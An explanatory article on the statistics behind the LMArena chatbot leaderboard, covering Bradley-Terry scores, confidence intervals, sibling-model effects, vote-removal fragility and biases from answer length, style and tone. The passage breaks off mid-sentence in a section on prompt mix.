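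The position term is the same in every converted battle. The company term helps a model whose company also produced the earlier turns. The program estimates both terms and the scores together from the votes. Suppose the left-hand model won 52% of the battles between equally strong models from unrelated companies. The position term would then be ln(52/48), or 0.08, which is worth about 14 points. Because the forecast would already include that advantage, a win from the left would raise a model's score a little less than a win from the right.

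If every model appears on each side equally often, the position bias cancels out on average. The company bias is more serious because it doesn't cancel out. A company whose models many people already chat with would benefit more often than a newcomer.

The correction probably removes most of this bias, depending on the cause. If visitors like answers that match the style of the earlier conversation, a single term for all companies is reasonable, though it removes only the average advantage. A company with an unusually loyal audience would keep some of its extra advantage. But people may also have picked a company because they like its answers, in which case the term removes some real preference too. Arena names the two terms in its changelog without giving their sizes, so it is hard to say how much they change the ranking.

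### From scores to ranks

The fit produces logarithms of strengths, which Arena converts to a chess-like scale:

Arena score = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀(strength)

Arena calls this step purely cosmetic because it doesn't affect any forecast. If the program uses natural logarithms, as Chiang and colleagues' formula does, the multiplier is 400 / ln 10, or about 174.

Rating gaps work as they do in chess. A model rated 10 points above its opponent should score about 51%, one rated 50 points above 57%, and one rated 100 points above 64%.

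Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval, which shows how far off it could be because of chance in which votes Arena collected. Arena used to calculate these intervals by bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the votes and refitting the scores each time. In July 2025 it switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computing. In LMArena's sample calculation, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has a variance of 10.85. The standard error is the square root of that, 3.29, and multiplying by 1.96 gives an interval of ±6.5 points.

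The intervals shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so halving their width takes four times as many votes. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents whose scores are well known, the half-width is roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 21 points at Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes.

Chiang and colleagues used a standard error that remains valid even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In that case, it measures the uncertainty in the best-fitting scores, but those scores may still poorly describe how particular pairs of models would do against each other. The confidence intervals also can't account for a change in who votes or what they ask, because more votes from the same crowd would only narrow them around the same scores.

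Arena has changed how it turns these intervals into ranks. In 2024 a model's rank was 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could share first place. Now Arena gives every model its own rank, in order of score, and adds a *rank spread* with the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest.
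- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose highest plausible score is above this model's lowest.

The old rank is the best rank in the new spread. Showing only that rank favored models with few votes, because their wide intervals can include high ranks that their scores don't support.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

The table shows the top eight text models in the week of November 9 to 15, 2026. The scores, votes and rank spreads come from Arena, and the model names match those in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The labels in brackets show how much reasoning each model is set to do. The last column shows each model's forecast share of the points against the leader, calculated with the Arena formula.

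| Rank | Model | Arena score | Votes | Rank spread | Expected score against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 | 49.4% |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 | 47.8% |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 | 47.3% |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 | 46.8% |
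| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 | 46.7% |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 | 46.6% |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 | 46.4% |

The leader's interval runs from 1516 to 1536. Two other models, Argon and Muse Wonder, have intervals that reach above 1516, so the leader's worst rank is third. Under the 2024 rule, these three would have shared first place and the next five would have shared third.

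Checking whether intervals overlap is a cautious test, however. The intervals for Google's leading model and Muse Wonder overlap by a point, but the uncertainty in the gap between two scores is smaller than the sum of their separate uncertainties. If the errors are roughly independent, the uncertainty in this gap is √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points. The gap is 15 points, so Google's model is probably ahead.

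Arena defines ties even more loosely, treating two models as tied whenever their rank spreads overlap. By that standard the leader is tied with Claude Opus 5.5 because both could be third, even though the leader's entire interval lies above Claude's. The rank spread helps readers avoid making too much of a model's exact rank, but it isn't a good way to decide whether one model is better than another.

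Two weeks later, the order at the top was much the same. In the week of November 23 to 29, IT之家 reported Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527, Gemini 4 Argon at 1520, and a newcomer, Gemini 4 Neon, tied with Muse Wonder at 1512. With a 7-point lead, Carbon should get 51% of the points against Argon. By the rule of thumb above, each model would need about 19,000 votes just to bring the uncertainty in the gap down to 7 points.

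Rating differences are small even far down the list. Claude Opus 4.8 was 30th that week with a rating of 1482, and by the formula, the leader should get only about 56% of the points against it. Even IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B, rated 1305 on Arena's November 22 list, should get about 22% of the points against the leader.

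## When one score per model does not fit the votes

The forecast that IBM's Granite 4.1 8B would get about 22% of the points against the leader relies on the product rule, because the two models may never have been compared directly. Fitting the scores doesn't test that rule.

Arena has released enough votes for outside researchers to check the rule by comparing two models' head-to-head results with the results their scores predict. The clearest failures involve closely related models.

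### Siblings

Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B are two sizes of one Meta model. The larger model won 64.7% of their 7,797 battles that had a clear winner. Their results against opponents they shared predict that it would win 60.3%. On Arena's scale, these win rates correspond to gaps of 105 and 73 points, respectively.

The example comes from Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, who analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labeled each pair of models as versions of one model, sizes of one generation, other models from one company, or unrelated. They then gave each kind of pair a multiplier, *k*:

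log-odds(A beats B) = *k* × (score of A − score of B)

Unrelated pairs have a *k* of 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. A higher *k* means votes are more lopsided than the scores imply. At *k* = 1.37, a forecast of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

| Kind of pair | *k*, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | *k*, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.24 |
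| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.17 |

The 2025 figures come from a much smaller release, with about 136,000 votes on 53 newer models. Together, its three multipliers differ from 1 by more than chance would explain, but any one of them could be close to 1. The newer votes support the earlier result but leave the current size of the effect uncertain.

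New models get many early battles, so launch timing could have produced the pattern. Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate score for each week, and the multipliers hardly changed. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a *k* of 0.99, so launching at about the same time isn't enough to produce the pattern.

Ties matter more, because the multipliers in the table leave them out and they are more common between versions of the same model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). Counting each tie as half a win, as Arena does, lowers the 2023–24 multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Voters tend either to call two versions of a model equal or to favor one quite firmly.

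### The red bus and the blue bus

A standard example from economics shows how Luce's choice axiom can fail when two options are near-copies. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1 whatever else is available, and the two buses are equally attractive, so the car's predicted share falls from a half to a third, with each bus also getting a third. In reality, the car would keep its half and the buses would share the rest. The economist Gerard Debreu made this objection in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music.

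The problem also appears with only two options, which is all Arena shows at a time. If the blue bus arrives a minute before the red one, people still choose each bus over the car about half the time. The buses therefore have nearly equal scores, and the product rule predicts a nearly even choice between them. But almost everyone would take the blue bus, because it is the same ride with less waiting.

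Thurstone's model can describe this if impressions can be correlated. When two items are near-copies, whatever makes one look good at a given moment probably makes the other look good too. The difference between them then fluctuates less, so a small real advantage decides more of the comparisons. If the impressions of unrelated models are uncorrelated and those of siblings have correlation ρ, then *k* is about 1/√(1 − ρ). A *k* of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

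It is less clear what siblings share. In the 2025 votes, pairs whose answers used similar words had higher multipliers, and once Bakshi and colleagues accounted for this similarity, the family labels added almost nothing. The labels still helped in the older votes. Disagreement between voters could also contribute, since someone who dislikes a company's style will dislike it in both siblings, and the dislike cancels out when the two are compared.

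They also tested the three-option version, using four language models as judges. When a near-copy of answer A replaced an unrelated third answer, the odds of choosing the outsider over A rose by about 10%, as the bus story predicts. But when they compared choices within the same prompt, the increase was about 3% and could have been zero. Siblings tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, which probably explains part of the 10% increase.

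Whatever the cause, the effect barely changes the ranking. With the multipliers added, the average model moved 2.2 points and none moved more than 8, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. No two siblings swapped places, because a multiplier stretches the gap between siblings without reversing it.

### Ties and hidden differences

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* estimates correlations between chatbots from the votes, without family labels. It also models ties. Statisticians have long had formulas for ties, including one in which a judge declares a tie when the difference between two items falls below a threshold. The standard formulas use a single number for the whole field's tendency to tie, and on 1.37 million Arena comparisons their errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting that tendency vary with the chatbots being compared cut the errors about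 a hundredfold. The top chatbots kept stable ranks across the statistical models, while those lower down moved more.

However, a better fit to old votes doesn't guarantee better forecasts. When Bakshi and colleagues tested the correlated model on votes not used to fit it, it improved on Bradley-Terry by at most about 0.02%. Their own family multipliers, combined with similar adjustments for ties, gained about 0.1%, mostly from forecasting ties. When they estimated the multipliers from the 2023–24 votes and applied them to the 2025 models, the gain in forecasting winners was too small to distinguish from zero.

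*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers a different reason one score might fail. Voters may split evenly between two answers because the answers are equally good or because the difference is hard to see. For example, two explanations of a tax rule might look equally helpful when one contains a wrong figure that few visitors would check. Bradley-Terry treats both cases as a small gap in quality.

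If some differences are easier to notice than others, the fit can even put the wrong model first. The following results are based on Xing's example, with A truly the best and C the worst, and 100 battles for each pair:

| Pair | Wins for the better model | Wins for the worse model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 88 | 12 |

Voters prefer the better model in every pair, but when all pairs meet equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks models by total wins. B has 128 wins and A has 120, so B's fitted rating is about 20 points higher. B leads because C's faults happen to be obvious next to B but hard to spot next to A, so B wins more votes against C than A does.

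Limited attention can't explain the sibling results. If voters were missing the differences between near-copies, their votes would be less decisive than the scores imply, but they are more decisive. Limited attention may still affect other pairs, but Arena's votes alone can't show which ones, because votes can split evenly both when voters miss a difference and when the models are equally good.

### Do the votes run in circles?

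A cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, would be a more serious failure, because no ranking can agree with all three results.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) identifies a cycle in Arena's early data among three small models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy. This is weak evidence that voters' preferences are circular, because three equally good models would produce a cycle by chance about one time in four, and a search through many sets of three will find some. The same data had a Condorcet winner, a model that beat each of the others head to head, so the cycle didn't affect first place.

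Xing tested a whole network of pairs at once instead of looking for single cycles. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs from a set of 57,477 Arena votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The test splits the log-odds of these pairs into a part that some set of scores can reproduce and a remainder that runs in cycles. The remainder would be 100% of the total variation in rock-paper-scissors, and it was 4.2% in the Arena votes.

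Chance alone creates some remainder, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which Bradley-Terry was exactly true. The remainder averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1 in 100 sets. Bradley-Terry is therefore probably wrong somewhere, but only slightly. No individual loop stood out, and when ties counted as half wins, the evidence fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

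A remainder like this can appear without any true cycles. In the example above, a majority prefers A to both of the others, but the log-odds don't add up around the loop. The sibling effect would also leave a remainder, because it widens the gap between two related models but not their gaps to a third.

If large cycles were common, rating systems that allow them should forecast better. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested this on Arena data with an average of about 23,000 votes per model. They forecast each result from the earlier ones and measured the error on a scale where guessing 50% every time gives 0.693. Elo's error was 0.6607. A system that gives each model several numbers, which lets it represent cycles, had an error of 0.6611, and forecasting each pair only from its own past results gave 0.6619. Tang and colleagues also rejected Bradley-Terry on the same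 data with a statistical test, so a model can fail such a test and still forecast as well as more complicated ones.

### Two votes out of 57,477

The order at the top can depend on very few votes, even if one score per model fits the votes well. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They couldn't try every set, since 57,477 votes form about 1.65 billion pairs, before counting larger sets.

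Instead, they used a shortcut from statistics. They fitted the scores once and calculated, for each vote, how much the gap between two models' scores would change if that vote counted slightly less. This depends partly on the difference between the actual and the forecast result, the same S − E as in Elo's update, so upsets tend to matter most. They then removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. Because of this second fit, every change of leader they report is real, although they may have missed smaller sets of votes whose removal would also change the leader.

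Removing two votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In each vote, a GPT-4 preview had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, favored the GPT-4 answer both times.

Two votes can only reverse a very small gap. For a model with 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, removing one loss with a forecast probability of 10% raises the score by about 0.3 points, so the two previews must have been almost level. When Huang and colleagues removed the second-placed model from the data, they had to drop 38 votes to change the leader. When they removed the second to fifth models, they had to drop 63, which is still only about 0.1% of the votes.

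Basketball rankings are similarly fragile. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. MT-Bench, a smaller chatbot comparison, used 80 prepared questions and mostly graduate students as judges. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. The researchers suggest that the expert judges and careful questions made the ranking more stable. MT-Bench also had only six models, so fewer were close to the top.

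### Changing votes instead of removing them

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the method to adding votes, reversing them and removing whole models. On the same Arena data, they changed the leader by reversing 3 votes, removing 5 or adding 9. Huang and colleagues needed 2 removals, so the exact count probably depends on details of the fit and the search. Reversing a vote has more effect than removing it because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. Someone trying to manipulate a leaderboard could use the same calculation.

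The framework also measures damage to the whole ranking, which was much harder to cause. After 30 reversals chosen to do the most harm, the rank correlation with the original order was still about 0.985. With 64 models, that means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs had changed order. Reversing votes at random had almost no effect.

Removing an entire model had a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by 10 places. Losing that many votes would change the order of some closely rated models anyway, and Arena normally keeps the votes of models it retires. But the result shows how much the order of two models can depend on a third that both have played.

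### Chosen votes and unlucky votes

Confidence intervals account for random variation in which votes Arena collected, but that variation is unlikely to remove exactly the votes whose loss would most affect the ranking. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, or about 575, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials.

For the two GPT-4 previews, both tests suggest that the order was close to a coin toss, but the tests can disagree in other cases. Suppose two models meet 10,000 times and one wins 5,098 battles to 4,902. That lead is barely statistically significant, but removing 197 of the winner's victories, about 2% of the votes, would reverse it. With a million battles, removing 0.2% of the votes would erase a barely significant lead. The fraction shrinks as the data grow, so removing a small share of carefully chosen votes can change which model is in first place even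 when the leaderboard had the right one there.

Ranks that take confidence intervals into account are steadier, but small changes to the votes can still alter them, because any cutoff leaves some model just on the wrong side of it. Under Arena's older rule, which allowed shared ranks, Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes to bring another model into first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average.

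Removing chosen votes is most useful for checking whether the votes are independent, which is an assumption behind the intervals. If a result depends on 30 votes, someone can read those 30 conversations and see whether they have anything in common.

### Large gaps, small gaps and siblings

Arena's scores are reliable enough to separate models that are far apart. A gap of more than 200 points, like the one between the leader and Granite 4.1 8B, is far larger than any shift from the family multipliers, and a few dozen votes wouldn't close it.

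The scores are a poor guide to first place among near-equals, such as Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which were only 4 points apart in mid-November 2026. The two are also siblings, but with so small a gap that hardly matters. Even a *k* of 1.37 would raise Carbon's forecast chance of beating Argon only from 50.6% to 50.8%.

For siblings 100 points apart, the same multiplier would raise the forecast from 64% to 69%. A company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one should therefore ask people to compare the two directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes with a clear winner gave the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates based on votes against other companies' models stayed about 2.5 points off, however many votes the researchers added.

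## Who votes and what they reward

More votes make a rating more precise, but they don't change who votes or what voters notice. Arena's voters are unpaid volunteers who judge answers to their own questions and can vote without checking whether either answer is true.

### Volunteers at a free website

Arena attracts people by giving them free access to many companies' chatbots. It describes its voters as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't give proportions. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the newest models. Such people probably know more about chatbots than the general public does, and may want different things from them.

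The vote log that Arena published in August 2024 identifies each voter only by a scrambled code based on a network address. People in one office can share an address, and one person can use several. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports 491,867 of these codes behind about 1.8 million votes, an average of fewer than four votes per code.

People can vote as often as they like, and a small group votes far more than the average. In the part of the log that Chen and colleagues analyzed most closely, the most active 1% of codes cast 22% of the votes, about 69 each. The Bradley-Terry fit treats all these votes as independent, so a few thousand frequent visitors with similar tastes can noticeably affect the scores, even if they all vote honestly.

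Voters' one advantage over hired judges is that they wrote the prompt and know what they wanted. Someone who asks for a birthday poem for their sister is the best person to pick the winner. But someone who asks when a treaty was signed probably doesn't know the answer, and may well vote for the wrong date if it comes with a better explanation.

### Crowd votes and expert votes

The main early evidence for trusting the crowd comes from comparing its votes with those of more careful judges. Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave the prompts and answers, without the models' names, to graduate students at UC Berkeley and asked them to check facts with a search engine. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

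| | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd agreed with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Crowd agreed with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, crowd | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the crowd's votes were of decent quality. The experts disagreed with each other mostly when the prompt had no single right answer. The crowd disagreed with the experts somewhat more often, mostly because visitors had made mistakes or missed factual errors.

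The agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo was much the stronger model in both match-ups. A voter who picked it every time, without reading anything, would have agreed with the first expert in about 89% of the Llama battles. The crowd managed 73%. Even if the crowd's votes and that expert's had been unrelated, apart from both favoring GPT-4 Turbo at the rates in the table, they would have agreed about 75% of the time. The same calculation gives 71% for the second expert in the GPT-3.5 battles, where the actual figure was 83%, so there the crowd clearly did respond to the same things as the expert. (Ties make these calculations approximate.)

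The win rates are better evidence. The crowd and the experts preferred the same model in both match-ups, but the experts' win rates imply gaps 65 to 170 points wider than the crowd's on Arena's scale. Careless voting and missed errors by some visitors could explain this, since random mistakes pull a win rate toward 50% without reversing it.

None of this tests whether the crowd can correctly rank models of nearly equal strength. In mid-November 2026, the top eight text models were within 25 points of each other. With gaps that small, the order could depend on a mild preference for one company's formatting or on a type of error that visitors rarely catch. The models in the 2024 comparison also made cruder mistakes than current ones, which may have made judging easier.

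### Longer answers win

A more recent experiment shows how strongly votes follow length. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared the chatbots in blind battles like Arena's. Some voted at COLM 2026, a research conference on language models, and others voted online.

The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the shorter one, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

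Voters' preference for longer answers is partly good judgment. Several of the chatbots gave very short answers, and about a fifth of the lowest-rated one's answers were under 150 characters, or roughly 25 words. A longer answer was often just more complete. But length can also win votes without adding anything useful, because a visitor who skims two answers can see at once which is longer, while checking which is right takes work.

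### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control after people asked why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. The correction adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds(A beats B) = score of A − score of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each *z* measures how much the two answers differ in one feature. The features are length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each coefficient γ measures how much that difference matters to voters.

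To calculate *z* for length, the program divides the difference between the two lengths by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens get a value of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens get 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The program then rescales the values so that 1 means one standard deviation, a fairly typical difference for that set of votes.

The program fits the coefficients and the models' scores together by maximum likelihood. It can separate length from quality because the lengths of the same two models' answers vary from one battle to the next. If model A does better against model B on prompts where A writes more, the fit attributes some of those wins to length. All models share one length coefficient, so votes on every pair help to estimate it.

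In the first fit, the coefficient for length was 0.249. Multiplied by 174 to convert it to Arena points, this gives an answer that is longer by one standard deviation an advantage of about 43 points, enough to win 56% of battles between equal models. If model A beats model B 60% of the time, it leads by 70 points. If A's answers are also usually longer by one standard deviation, style control would attribute 43 of those points to length, leaving A 27 points ahead.

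The formatting coefficients were much smaller, between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length.

Here is how some well-known models' overall ranks changed. Several models could share a rank under Arena's rule at the time.

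| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The two small models fell and the Claude models rose, which fits the complaints that prompted the work. OpenAI's top model stayed first in every version. LMSYS said that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and it moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts.

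Style control began as an option and has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues. One exception is the leaderboard for models that search the web, which Arena opened in August 2025. Arena soon returned to the ordinary formula there because style affected those votes differently.

### Two sets of coefficients

RSI Arena used the same four features, so its coefficients can be compared with those Arena published in 2024. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

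| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The length coefficients are compatible, since Arena's value lies inside both intervals. The clearest difference is in lists, which mattered several times as much in RSI Arena as in Arena. Arena's value for lists is below both intervals.

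I wouldn't be surprised if much of the remaining difference were noise, because RSI Arena's two fits used only 795 and 1,096 votes.

The units also differ, because each set of votes has its own standard deviation. Ten chatbots trained with different recipes probably varied more in their habits than Arena's commercial models did, so one standard deviation may be a bigger visible difference among them.

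Both sets of votes support correcting for style, but not using one arena's coefficients in another. Even within RSI Arena, the effect of bold text disappeared between two rounds held about a week apart.

### Is style part of quality?

One objection to style control is that good style is useful. Numbered steps make software easier to install, and a worked solution teaches more than a bare answer. LMSYS raised a version of this problem. When a model explains its reasoning step by step, the answer gets longer and may also get better, and the fit can't separate the effects of length and quality on the vote. It may therefore subtract some of the answer's quality as if it were style.

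Between the two rounds of RSI Arena, the agents received the votes on their own chatbots and trained them further. The chatbot that had come last went from a median of 61 tokens per answer to 508. Its rating, measured against an NVIDIA reference model that took part in both rounds, rose by 172 points even with style control, which corrects for length. If only length had changed and the correction had worked perfectly, the rating should have stayed the same. More likely, the longer answers contained things people wanted, though a single coefficient may also correct poorly for such an extreme change.

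The ordinary score predicts which model people will pick when they see the answers as written. The style-controlled score estimates which they would pick if the answers were equally long and similarly formatted. In RSI Arena's second round, the NVIDIA model and the best agent-trained chatbot were almost level with style control, at 1,054 and 1,061. Without it, the NVIDIA model led by 93 points, and in a set of extra battles between the two, it won 39 of 65 and lost 18. The ordinary score is relevant to someone who will use a chatbot as it comes, while a developer who can change the formatting with one line of instructions may care more about the style-controlled score.

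A randomized experiment would give a better estimate of how much style affects votes. Researchers could rewrite the same answer at several lengths, without changing the facts, and see how the votes change. LMSYS planned trials of this kind in 2024. Until such results replace the current coefficients, style control is best treated as a rough adjustment that probably removes credit for some real quality as well as for padding.

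### Missed mistakes and friendly answers

Voters read the answers, at least well enough to notice an obvious failure. Huang, Wang and colleagues included battles where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 261 of these 269 checks. But the researchers also discarded 23% of the ordinary votes in the first round and 9% in the second, partly by checking whether the voter had had time to read both answers.

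A wrong fact in a fluent answer is much harder to spot. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got higher ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. These judges hadn't chosen the questions, so Arena's visitors, who write their own, might do better on subjects they know. Still, Chiang and colleagues found that real Arena voters also missed errors.

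Votes carry information about ability. Across RSI Arena's ten chatbots, the style-controlled ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with progress on 12 standard tests, but they correlated almost not at all with scores on competition mathematics. The chatbot with the best score on one such exam came eighth with voters. It often reasoned for so long that it had little room left for an answer, so voters had good reason to mark it down.

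Tone also affects votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, used a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, which LMArena suggests is because some visitors ask chatbots to insult them.

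These win rates exaggerate the effect of tone, because cheerful answers also tend to differ in other ways. When LMArena added length and formatting to the fit, the difference between the coefficients for very positive and neutral tone shrank by more than a third. Emojis made almost no difference. Once the fit included tone, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

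Flattery, such as telling someone that their weak essay is excellent, differs from a friendly tone, and the tone study didn't test it directly. But one of the study's examples of a very positive answer shows how the problems can combine. Asked which actor had a Doberman called Kirk, the chatbot praised the "delightful question", named James Dean, and added stories about the dog riding in his Porsche. The right answer is probably William Shatner, who played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek* and has kept Dobermans for years. A visitor who didn't know that could easily have enjoyed the answer and voted for it. Style control would correct only for the length and formatting of an answer like this, because its four standard features don't include tone.

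### Rising standards

Voters' standards also change over time. People often complain that a chatbot has got worse, and sometimes they're right, because companies update models without renaming them. To rule out such updates, Chen and colleagues used 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models with fixed versions, and compared later votes on each pair with earlier ones.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose for all 14 model pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

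Meanwhile, the models on Arena were improving quickly. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Voters became pickier about as fast as the models improved, so the share of all battles in which they rejected both answers rose only from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end.

There are other possible explanations, such as harder prompts, changes in how companies ran the models, or a redesigned voting page. Chen and colleagues tested these by repeating the calculation on narrower sets of votes:

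| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Easy English prompts with a single exchange | 1.30 |
| Pairs whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Votes between one change to the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| The same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
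| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise within individual voters matters most, since it means the harsher average did not come only from skeptics replacing enthusiasts. People who first voted in 2024 were also more likely to reject a given pair than people who first voted in 2023, perhaps because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere.

Seeing a strong model in one battle didn't make people judge more harshly in the next, so the effect probably builds up over months of experience with better AI.

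The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people. It contains no prompt text, only labels such as language and difficulty, so prompts could have become harder in ways the labels miss. On prompts that many visitors repeated, the rise was similar, at 1.61 points a month, but there were too few votes to rule out no rise at all. The data can't show whether people wanted more from an answer or had become better at finding its faults. They end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards have kept rising since.

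### Why comparisons hold up better

People's choices between models hardly changed while "both are bad" votes were rising. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes on the same pairs of models changed by an average of 0.00 percentage points a month, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. That share had fallen in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes and only early models, but it was steady from December 2023 onward.

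Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. A voter rejects both answers if neither reaches some minimum standard, and otherwise picks the better one. If a voter privately rates two answers 6 and 5 out of 10, they pick the first when their minimum is 4 and reject both when it rises to 7. Even then, they would prefer the first if they had to choose. Thurstone saw the same advantage in comparing handwriting samples, where a judge's generous mood cancels out.

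A leaderboard based on marks out of ten would have no such protection. A model graded in 2023 would have faced more lenient judges than one graded in 2024, and an unchanged model would appear to decline. When Chen and colleagues tracked rejections separately for 18 unchanged models, 17 seemed to be getting worse. Subtracting the monthly change measured on *other* models' pairs cut the average rise in rejections from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Anyone who needs absolute ratings can use the same method by keeping some old models and measuring how much the judges' standards have changed.

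Arena's scores aren't completely protected either, because Arena counts "both are bad" as a tie. Suppose 64% of the votes on a pair are decisive and the better model wins two-thirds of those. With ties counted as half wins, it scores 60.7% and leads by 75 points. If pickier voters reduce the decisive share to 50%, its score falls to 58.3% and its lead to 58 points, even though nobody has changed their mind about which model is better. On the version of the leaderboard without ties, the lead would be 120 points in both cases.

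## Which prompts are asked

Arena's visitors write the questions and judge the answers, so a model's score is an average over whatever they ask. A model can rise or fall because visitors start asking different questions, even if it wins as often as before on each kind.

Suppose model A beats model B on 60% of coding prompts and 45% of all other prompts, leaving ties aside. If *c* is the share of prompts about coding, A's overall win rate is:

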